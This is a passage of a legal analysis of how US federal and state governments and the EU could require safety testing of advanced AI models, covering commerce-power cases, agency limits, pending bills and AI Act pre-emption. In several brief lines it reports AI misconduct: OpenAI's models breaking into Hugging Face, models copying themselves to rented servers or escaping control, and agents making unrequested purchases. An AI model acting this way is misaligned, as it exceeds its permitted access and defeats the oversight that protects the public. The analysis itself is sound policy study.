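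One customer with employees in Canada sued, but Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The withdrawal did not settle whether Commerce had the power to impose the controls.

### Buyers, borders and the test rule

Consumer protection law and export law can apply to different conduct involving the same model. If a Canadian buys access to a model with a false safety certificate, the FTC can act because the company misled a buyer. Export law may not apply, since remote use is probably not an export. If the company then gives the model's weights to a foreign army and discloses the dangers, export law can apply even without a sale or deception.

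The test rule covers a company that may do neither. For example, a developer in Nevada might employ only US citizens, run its model in its own data centre and sell nothing. The FTC could argue that running an untested model is an unfair practice because it is likely to injure consumers. *Neovi* and Rite Aid make that argument credible against a single company with obviously reckless practices. To turn it into a rule for all developers, the FTC would have to prove likely injury from models that have not yet hurt anyone, complete a slow rulemaking procedure and contend with court doctrines that limit how far agencies may stretch old statutes.

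Export law is a less obvious way to require safety tests. Most leading US developers employ foreign nationals, some of whom need access to model weights and other technical details. The Commerce Department could require a licence for that access and grant it only after an independent safety test. For companies with such staff, the condition would work much like the test rule, even for models they never release. But a company could avoid the test by keeping foreign staff away from the model, which would not make the model safer.

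## The US commerce power and what agencies may do with it

Neither the FTC nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to make the Nevada developer test its model. Congress could require the test directly if it has the constitutional power to do so. That would most likely be the commerce power, which already supports federal laws on wages, drugs and endangered species.

### What Congress may regulate as commerce

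In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court listed three things Congress may regulate under the commerce power. The first is the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways and telephone networks. The second is the instrumentalities of that commerce, such as trains and aircraft, along with people and goods that move between states. The third is activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, even if they take place within one state.

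The commerce power easily covers a model that customers use over the internet, because lower courts treat the internet as a channel or instrumentality of commerce. Regulating a model that runs only inside its developer's building is harder to justify, because Congress would probably have to show that running it substantially affects commerce.

*Lopez* arose after a student carried a handgun into his San Antonio school. The government defended the federal ban on guns in schools by arguing that they affect interstate commerce by causing violence, which raises insurance costs, and disrupting education, which makes workers less productive. The Court rejected this argument because it would let Congress regulate almost anything, including marriage and divorce. It also noted that the law did not require any link between the particular gun and interstate commerce. Congress added that requirement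 in 1996, so the ban now covers guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it. Federal appeals courts have upheld the revised law.

In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court. Congress had collected years of evidence that such violence cost the economy billions of dollars, but the Court held that Congress could not regulate noneconomic violent crime based only on its total effect on the economy.

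The Court gives Congress much more room to regulate economic activity. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), federal agents had destroyed six cannabis plants that Diane Monson grew at home in California for her own medical use, which state law allowed. The Court upheld the federal ban because all homegrown cannabis taken together could affect supply and demand in the national market, even though that market was illegal. It relied on a 1942 case about a farmer who grew wheat for use on his own farm and sold none of the disputed crop. Farmers who grow their own wheat buy less from others, which affects the national market.

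*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) added a distinction between activity and inactivity. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance. Five justices concluded that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people enter a market, because someone who declines to buy insurance is not doing anything commercial. The requirement survived only because a different majority upheld it as a tax.

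### Training and internal use as economic activity

The insurance case poses little difficulty for the test rule, because the rule applies only to developers who have chosen to build or run a highly capable model. The case might matter if Congress ordered a company that had stopped building and running AI models to keep a safety laboratory open.

The best argument for federal power is that a trained model is a product with a large national market. A company that uses its own model to write software or design drugs may hire fewer contractors and buy fewer products from other companies, much as the farmer in *Wickard v. Filburn* bought less wheat. It may also use the model to build its next commercial model. One company's internal use might have a small effect, but *Raich* lets Congress consider the combined effect of all such companies.

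*Constitutional Collision* (2026), an article by the law firm MBHB, applies *Raich* differently. It points out that people who use a model send data to servers and consume bandwidth and electricity, which have interstate markets. But charging a phone at home also consumes electricity, and the Court is unlikely to accept that Congress can therefore regulate every use of a phone. The comparison with *Raich* works better if the commodity is the model, not the electricity.

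The Trump administration's position also helps the case for federal power. Its March 2026 proposal for AI legislation, which MBHB quotes, calls AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon". The proposal uses this description to argue against state regulation, but a court that accepted it for that purpose could hardly find that Congress had no power over development.

### A charity that never sells its model

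The hardest case for Congress would be a noncommercial model built and run in a single state. Suppose a charity in Texas trains a highly capable model to help its staff study medieval manuscripts. The charity employs only Texans, trains the model on text they have transcribed, draws power from Texas's largely separate electricity grid, and gives only its staff access to the model.

The charity could argue that its research is no more an economic activity than carrying a gun. Congress might answer that an escaped model could cause a pandemic or shut down the banking system, at enormous cost. This danger is the most important reason for the test rule, but relying on it is risky under *Morrison*, where the Supreme Court rejected the combined costs of violence as a basis for federal power. The government could try to distinguish the cases, since a model that attacked payment systems would disrupt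 commerce directly rather than through a long chain of effects on victims' work and spending.

Congress would do better to argue that exempting noncommercial models would undermine its rules for commercial ones. In *Raich*, the Court worried that homegrown cannabis would be diverted into the illegal market. Model weights are much easier to divert than cannabis, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, went further than the majority, arguing that the "necessary and proper" clause lets Congress regulate even noneconomic local activity when a wider scheme of commercial regulation would otherwise fail.

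Congress could also limit the rule to models trained on chips that had crossed a state or national border, copying its repair of the school gun law. Nearly all advanced AI chips have crossed one. The Supreme Court has not decided whether such a link is enough by itself, but lower courts have usually accepted it for guns.

Federal licensing of dangerous research that is not for sale has a precedent in nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act, which refers to both interstate commerce and national defence, requires universities to get a federal licence to run even a small research reactor. No Supreme Court decision settles whether the commerce power alone would support these licences, but Congress has long claimed the authority to require them.

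Congress would therefore probably win even against the charity, provided the test rule was part of a law that also covered commercial developers. The law should expressly mention noncommercial models, since the Court may read a general law narrowly to keep it out of local matters, as it did in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Few developers would resemble the charity, because a training run above the threshold in the House and Senate bills described earlier probably costs tens of millions of dollars, and most organisations with that much to spend on a model expect to earn something from it.

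### How this differs from the EU's power

The US test concerns the activity that Congress regulates, whereas the EU test concerns what the law does for the market. An Article 114 law has to remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. Congress does not have to help commerce, and in *Raich* it was trying to eliminate a market. It used the same power in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to stop hotels from turning away Black guests, and the Supreme Court held that the Act's moral purpose did not make it invalid.

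Congress could adopt the test rule even if no state had or planned an AI law, because running the models would affect commerce just as much. Without any such laws among its member states, existing or planned, the EU would have trouble pointing to national differences that its law would prevent. A separate law for models that companies never intend to release, the weakest case under Article 114, would also be easier to defend in the US if those companies used the models in their business.

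The commerce power has a limit that the EU power lacks. In *Lopez* and *Morrison*, the Court asked whether the regulated activity was economic, and carrying a gun would not have qualified however much regulating it benefited trade. But the American standard is easier to meet for AI companies, most of which sell expensive services. Congress's failure to adopt the test rule is therefore mostly a failure to use a power it has. The First Amendment restricts how Congress may use that power, particularly if the test examines what a model writes, but does not remove it.

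### Why agencies cannot simply license models

A federal agency can use the commerce power only after Congress gives it some of that power by law. Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that no agency had the authority to restrict the most advanced models before release, although some could regulate particular uses. For example, the Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in a medical device, but it cannot require a license for a general model just because someone might use it to design a toxin.

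Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency plan to reduce carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The agency relied on a law that let it choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. Those words could be read to include the plan, but the Court found them too vague to let the agency restructure the energy market.

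Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to an AI licensing scheme, noting that private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. This seems right for a general scheme. MBHB doubts that courts would find broad authority over AI in the FTC's 1914 founding statute.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made it harder for agencies to read old statutes broadly, even when the question is not a major one. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and Mark and Scher explain that this depends partly on whether the agency has been consistent. That could weaken the Commerce Department's position if it again treated remote use of a model as an export, because its own bureau had earlier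 advised otherwise.

Neither doctrine stops Congress from explicitly giving an agency wide discretion. Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, but the Court has seldom found a law too vague to provide one. In 2025, for example, it upheld a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission decide how much telephone companies must contribute to a fund for wider access to phone and internet services. A statute that told an agency to test whether AI models help with biological weapons, and to block those that help substantially, would be much more specific than many existing laws.

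The Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic shows the limits of Mark and Scher's conclusion. Agencies may therefore be able to stop a particular model quickly, on doubtful authority, but unable to set the same safety test for everyone.

### The time it takes to make a rule

Even an agency with clear authority might be too slow, because a new way of training models could make a test obsolete before the agency finished writing it. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days for a significant proposed rule, a public comment period that usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and a second White House review of up to 90 days. The agency also has to answer the comments. If it wants to send the same questions to ten or more people or companies, it needs a separate approval that can take more than 200 days.

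Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation officials used this exception to issue rules for revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk, and an appeals court upheld their decision even though they did not issue the rules until 2003. But in 2022 a district court found that health officials had misused the exception when they required masks on public transport. Mark and Scher therefore recommend that Congress exempt an AI regulator from some of these procedures in advance. Outsiders would then have fewer chances to catch mistakes, such as a badly designed test that could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

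### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models, those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that helps the government obtain what it needs for national defence.

The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private contracts, restrict the hoarding of scarce materials and require companies to provide information. Mark and Scher argue that these powers are for securing supplies, not restricting dangerous products. The president might be able to make a cloud company serve the military first, but the hoarding power would not cover model weights, which are not scarce in the act's sense because anyone who has them can copy them.

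The power to collect information was a better basis for the reporting duty, but it would not support the test rule. Under the reporting duty, a company could have reported that its model failed every safety test and then released it anyway. No court ruled on the order before President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later he replaced it with an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which had no reporting duty for developers.

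### What the tariff ruling means for emergency action

A president who considered an AI model an immediate danger might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act lets the president investigate, block and prohibit many transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on imports from most countries.

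In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", but the six justices in the majority refused to find a vast power in a few general words. Chief Justice Roberts and two of the others applied the major questions doctrine and rejected the argument that emergency laws are exempt from it. The remaining three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so there was no majority for using the doctrine.

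The ruling leaves intact the president's express powers under IEEPA, which include blocking and prohibiting transactions. A president could therefore probably use the act to stop an American company from selling a dangerous model to a foreign government, subject to exceptions such as the one for informational materials. The Nevada developer's case is different because the developer has no foreign customers or staff and the danger comes from inside the United States. Before the ruling, Mark and Scher suggested that emergency legislation might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. That now looks doubtful for a purely domestic model, however urgent the danger, unless Congress passes a law for that purpose.

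### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing the federal government has to an AI safety tester. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency in the Commerce Department. As Mark and Scher explain, NIST can develop standards and encourage companies to adopt them, but it cannot enforce them.

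CAISI can test a model if the developer agrees. If it found that the model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it could warn the company and the rest of the government, but it could not forbid the company to run the model. CAISI's existence also rests on executive decisions. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a later administration to close CAISI, but would not in itself make it a regulator.

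The White House has mostly asked companies to cooperate instead of seeking compulsory powers. An executive order in June invited them to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Companies may have felt less free to refuse than this suggests, because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its models offline less than two weeks after the order.

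In September the White House issued another order and announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The accord initially had no deadlines, but in December its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027.

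The test rule would require an outside auditor, among other things. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the labs' pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and keep using an untested model throughout the audit.

### Proposals for a power to block unsafe models

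Several members of Congress want to replace these promises with legal duties. In July 2026 a bipartisan group introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The group cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A shutdown power would help after officials had noticed a danger, whereas the test rule is meant to find the danger before anyone uses the model.

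In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The bill would also override some state laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

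By mid-September, the negotiators had not agreed on how strong the blocking power should be and had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November elections and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). She had already called for national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

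On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill of Anthropic's own that the company had been circulating in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that it would apply only to risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The department would first have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). That would give companies strong protection against arbitrary decisions, but it is nearly the reverse of the test rule, because the developer could go ahead unless the government proved an imminent danger. Proving this might be impossible for a model that nobody outside the company had examined. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the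 draft's wording on state laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three more detailed proposals by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models.

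The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the test rule. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) and then released a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep humans meaningfully involved in AI research.

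Advocacy groups had asked for something similar in September. In a coalition letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they told senators that models needed more examination before internal and external deployment, and that audits should be mandatory and independent.

Such express powers would largely answer the objection that no agency has authority over advanced models. The commerce power would probably support them too, because they regulate how companies develop and use valuable products. A greater weakness is how long most of them would take to come into effect. Hashim and colleagues note that the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately under the SAFE AI Act, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. A company could train and replace several models in that time.

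The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will have more influence over which ones get a vote. President Trump could veto a bill that gave the government more control over AI companies than the White House wanted, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

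## When one government's rules stop others from filling the gaps

Congress has not passed a safety law for the most advanced AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have. All three make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require outside audits. An EU member state would find it much harder to pass such a law, because the AI Act already governs the same companies.

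A market law is meant to remove differences between national rules, so it can stop countries from adding their own. Suppose an EU law requires toasters to switch off when they overheat, and Sweden also wants them to have a fireproof cord. If the EU law sets only a minimum, Sweden can require the cord. Under maximum harmonisation, where the EU standard is also the strictest that a member state may impose, Sweden has to allow the sale of toasters with ordinary cords. That is reasonable if EU lawmakers studied ordinary cords and found them safe. But the effect may be the same if they never considered cords or could not agree on a rule for them.

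### What the AI Act blocks

The AI Act mostly uses maximum harmonisation. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the act's main effect is probably to displace national rules. On this view, the act occupies almost the whole policy space for AI systems but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of them. Without objecting to harmonisation, the article argues that people focus on the act's detailed requirements and overlook its real purpose, which is to stop the market from fragmenting.

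An AI agent that books holidays, for example, is not on the act's high-risk list. Its provider must ensure users know they are dealing with AI, but has few other duties under the act. If such agents began making purchases nobody had asked for, Denmark might want to test each one before it went on sale. Recital 1 suggests that Denmark could not do so, because it rules out national restrictions that the act does not explicitly allow.

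Denmark could answer that a recital only helps courts to interpret a law and cannot override its binding provisions. It could also argue that lawmakers did not harmonise the rules for systems on which they placed no duties. The act's structure makes the second argument difficult, because lawmakers sorted systems by risk and encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for those below the high-risk category. That looks like a decision that these systems need no compulsory safeguards. The article is probably right about AI systems, though the Court of Justice has not decided the point.

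The EU AI Act has a separate chapter of duties for providers of general-purpose models and gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce it, although Recital 1 does not mention these models. If France required its own safety test before a company could release such a model, the law would probably be invalid because it would add to the EU's duties for the same companies and risks.

France might have more freedom over models used only in research. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, and member states can normally regulate what an EU law excludes. But Recital 1 lists development among the things that states may not restrict. If the Court gave more weight to the exclusion, France could require safety tests for these models. The EU's own power to regulate the internal market is also weakest here. France would still have to justify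 any burden on companies from other member states, for example on grounds of public security.

### The exits in Article 114

Article 114(4) lets a state ask to keep a stricter national rule that it already had when the EU adopted the harmonising law, if the rule serves a need such as public security, human health or the environment. The state does not have to produce new scientific evidence. In 2003 the Court annulled a Commission decision that had stopped Denmark from keeping its strict limits on nitrites in meat, because the Commission had not taken proper account of scientific advice. Public security and health are broad enough to include loss of control, but no member state had a law on loss of control when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

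Paragraph 5 covers new national rules and is much narrower. The state needs new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and its rule must address a problem that is specific to that state and arose after the EU law. Austria tried to use this paragraph to let the province of Upper Austria ban genetically modified crops, citing the province's many small and organic farms. The Commission refused, and in 2007 the Court upheld the refusal because Austria had shown neither new evidence nor a problem specific to the province.

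A state worried about loss of control would have new evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but it would struggle to meet the other conditions. Public security and human health can justify keeping an old rule but not introducing a new one, and a model that copies itself to rented servers is hardly an environmental problem. The risk is also not specific to one member state. The state might argue that uncontrolled agents endanger staff at AI laboratories, but that would justify protecting those workers, not banning the use of untested models.

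If a state applies, the Commission has six months to decide, and the state's rule counts as approved if the Commission does not answer. The Commission can take up to six more months if the case is complex and human health is not in danger. Under paragraph 8, a state can also raise a specific public health problem, and the Commission must immediately consider whether to propose EU measures. A government that feared an AI-assisted pandemic could use paragraph 8 to get a prompt answer from the Commission, but not to pass its own rule.

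Paragraph 10 calls for safeguard clauses, which let national authorities take provisional measures under EU supervision. The AI Act has one for AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, but it does not cover general-purpose models. A national authority could use it against a dangerous agent that a local start-up built on another developer's model, but usually not against an agent sold by the model's own developer, because the AI Office now supervises most of those.

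Article 114 therefore gives a member state almost no way to pass a new law on loss of control. EU lawmakers could change this by amending the AI Act. In 2015, after years of disputes like Austria's, they amended the rules on genetically modified crops so that member states could ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or agricultural policy. That amendment was also based on Article 114, so a market law can allow stricter national rules. But a law that allowed too many of them would be harder to justify as a market law, as the first tobacco directive showed.

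### What stays national

The AI Act explicitly lets member states pass stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification, and laws that better protect workers when employers use AI. States also keep most of their power over criminal law. In 2025, for example, Italy made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. Such a law punishes people who misuse AI but does not require developers to test their systems.

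National security is the largest power that member states keep, but France would struggle to present a general safety law for commercial models as a security measure. In a 2020 case about retaining phone and internet records, the Court held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by acting to protect national security.

### State laws and the dormant Commerce Clause

American states have a general "police power" to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, considers the states' claim to regulate strongest when a problem is local and the federal claim strongest when it concerns interstate commerce or national security. An AI problem can be both, for example if a model trained in California helped someone in Ohio poison a reservoir.

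Even if Congress has passed no law on a subject, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause, because judges infer it from a power that Congress has not used. Few state AI laws openly favour local companies, so the dispute is mostly about whether they burden interstate commerce too heavily.

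Under the usual test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know the high-quality melons came from there. The grower had been packing them just across the border in California and would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court found this burden clearly excessive.

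*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such cases harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in very small pens, although nearly all of those farms were in other states. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls business elsewhere. On *Pike*, four of the five justices in the majority thought the producers had not alleged a large enough burden. Justice Barrett, the fifth, thought they had, but that judges cannot weigh money against the welfare of pigs.

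Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has published the best-known argument against state laws on AI development. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) emphasises that six justices in *Ross* wanted to keep the *Pike* test. It also says that the four dissenters would have invalidated the pork law, but they would only have sent the case back to a lower court.

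### Whether frontier-model laws burden commerce too much

Perault and Ramaswamy want states to regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and to leave the development of models to Congress. Frazier's argument, described earlier, would exclude the states more completely. New York's bill on advanced models, which the governor had not yet signed when Perault and Ramaswamy wrote, covered any model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. They point out that a developer in Seattle might be liable because a stranger had built a New York service on its model. In *Ross*, a farmer could raise some pigs to Californian standards and sell the rest elsewhere. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no such choice, because it can forbid people to use the model in New York but has no good way to stop them.

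This is a serious objection to holding developers responsible for what strangers do with open models. Perault and Ramaswamy's claim that such laws would overwhelm small companies is weaker. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have a separate category for developers with large revenues. Few start-ups can afford such a training run. The claim applies better to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which had no computing threshold.

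After *Ross*, compliance costs alone are seldom enough to defeat a state law, and writing a safety plan costs little compared with training an advanced model. A developer would have a better case if two states made conflicting demands. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on lorries. Arkansas required straight ones, so a lorry could not legally drive through both states without changing its mudguards.

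The three laws on advanced models do not yet create this problem. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

The test rule would be easiest to defend if California applied it to models that companies run in California, where several leading developers are based. The state would then be regulating conduct within its own borders, though a company could respond by moving the work to Nevada. New York would have a much weaker case if it barred a Texas company from running a model in Texas because New Yorkers might use it later. *Ross* did not settle how far a state can go in regulating conduct elsewhere, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales made entirely in other states.

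### Lawsuits against state AI laws

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has challenged laws in at least three states. It sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's algorithmic discrimination law, arguing in part that the law burdened interstate commerce, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side but on a different ground, alleging that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination that promotes diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states.

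Colorado agreed not to enforce the law until two weeks after the court ruled on a request to block it. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one about automated decisions. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the agreement, xAI can still ask the court to block the new law once Colorado finishes writing the detailed rules, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. But EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests the replacement may have removed the basis for some or all of xAI's claims.

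xAI has been less successful in other court cases. A court refused to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and Jenner & Block report that xAI took the case to a federal appeals court. In July xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

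The Minnesota suit relies only on the First Amendment. If xAI won, Congress could not pass the same ban either, because freedom of speech limits both levels of government. A win under the dormant Commerce Clause would leave Congress free to pass the ban. None of these three cases concerns a law on catastrophic risk, so they will not directly settle whether states may regulate the development of advanced models.

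### The moratorium and the executive order

Congress can override state laws that courts would uphold. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws specific to AI. Bullock describes how supporters in the Senate shortened the pause to five years, exempted laws that apply generally, and made the pause a condition of new broadband funding. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but sees persistent pressure to centralise power over AI.

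President Trump returned to the subject in December 2025 with an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Colorado's was the only state law the order named. Commerce had not published its list when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit in late April.

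The order also requires federal agencies to consider whether they can refuse discretionary grants to states that pass or enforce conflicting AI laws, according to *The executive order that proved Brussels right* (Scannell, 2026). The FTC must explain how the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI outputs. The theory is that a law against biased answers may force a company to make its model less truthful and so deceive its customers.

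These measures are much weaker than a statute. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that a federal agency can pre-empt state law only if Congress has given it that power. The FTC can publish its view of what counts as deception, but a judge would not have to accept it. Grant conditions may put more pressure on states that depend on federal money, though agencies also need authority from Congress to impose them.

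### Whether Congress can ban state laws and put nothing in their place

Some opponents of the moratorium argued that it would have been unconstitutional. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. Telling states not to regulate AI appears to be much the same kind of order.

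Riggs argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would be valid. Under *Murphy*, Congress can override state laws by regulating private people or by giving them rights. The betting provision in that case did neither, and instead tried to make states keep their own bans. A moratorium could give companies a federal right not to be subject to state AI laws. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 works this way, although it is worded as a ban on states regulating fares and routes.

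Riggs also rejects the claim that Congress must supply its own rules when it removes state rules. No Supreme Court decision has struck down an explicit pre-emption clause for that reason. Courts have long used the dormant Commerce Clause to invalidate state laws where no federal rules exist, and Riggs sees no reason why Congress could not do the same by statute.

A moratorium that blocked only new laws would be harder to describe as a right. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then imposes the moratorium, and Montana later passes the same ban. Students in Montana could ignore their state's law while students in California had to obey theirs, so Americans would have no common right to use AI for essays. Riggs answers that the right protects people from a kind of law and need not protect any particular conduct. Similarly, the constitutional guarantee of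 religious freedom protects Catholics from laws that single out religion, but it does not let them speed on their way to Mass.

This answer is convincing, and Congress could make the moratorium safer by following Riggs's advice to write it as an immunity for companies and individuals. Riggs still considers broad pre-emption without a federal standard a bad idea. If that is right, the case against a moratorium is about policy, because Congress has the power to impose one.

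### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined pre-emption with federal rules. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the largest would need a licensed outside auditor. It would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still regulate what happens after deployment and apply general laws such as product liability.

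*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, divides the affected laws into those the draft would "federalize", which are the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, and those it would pre-empt, including California's law on training-data summaries. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself makes no such distinction. States would lose the power to strengthen even the federalised laws, though their attorneys general could help enforce the federal version.

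Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed but thinks its pre-emption would make the draft harmful overall. No existing federal law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", and Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law forbade California from controlling slaughterhouses, but the state tried to do so by banning the sale of meat from animals they had handled in certain ways. The Court treated the sales ban as a command to the slaughterhouses.

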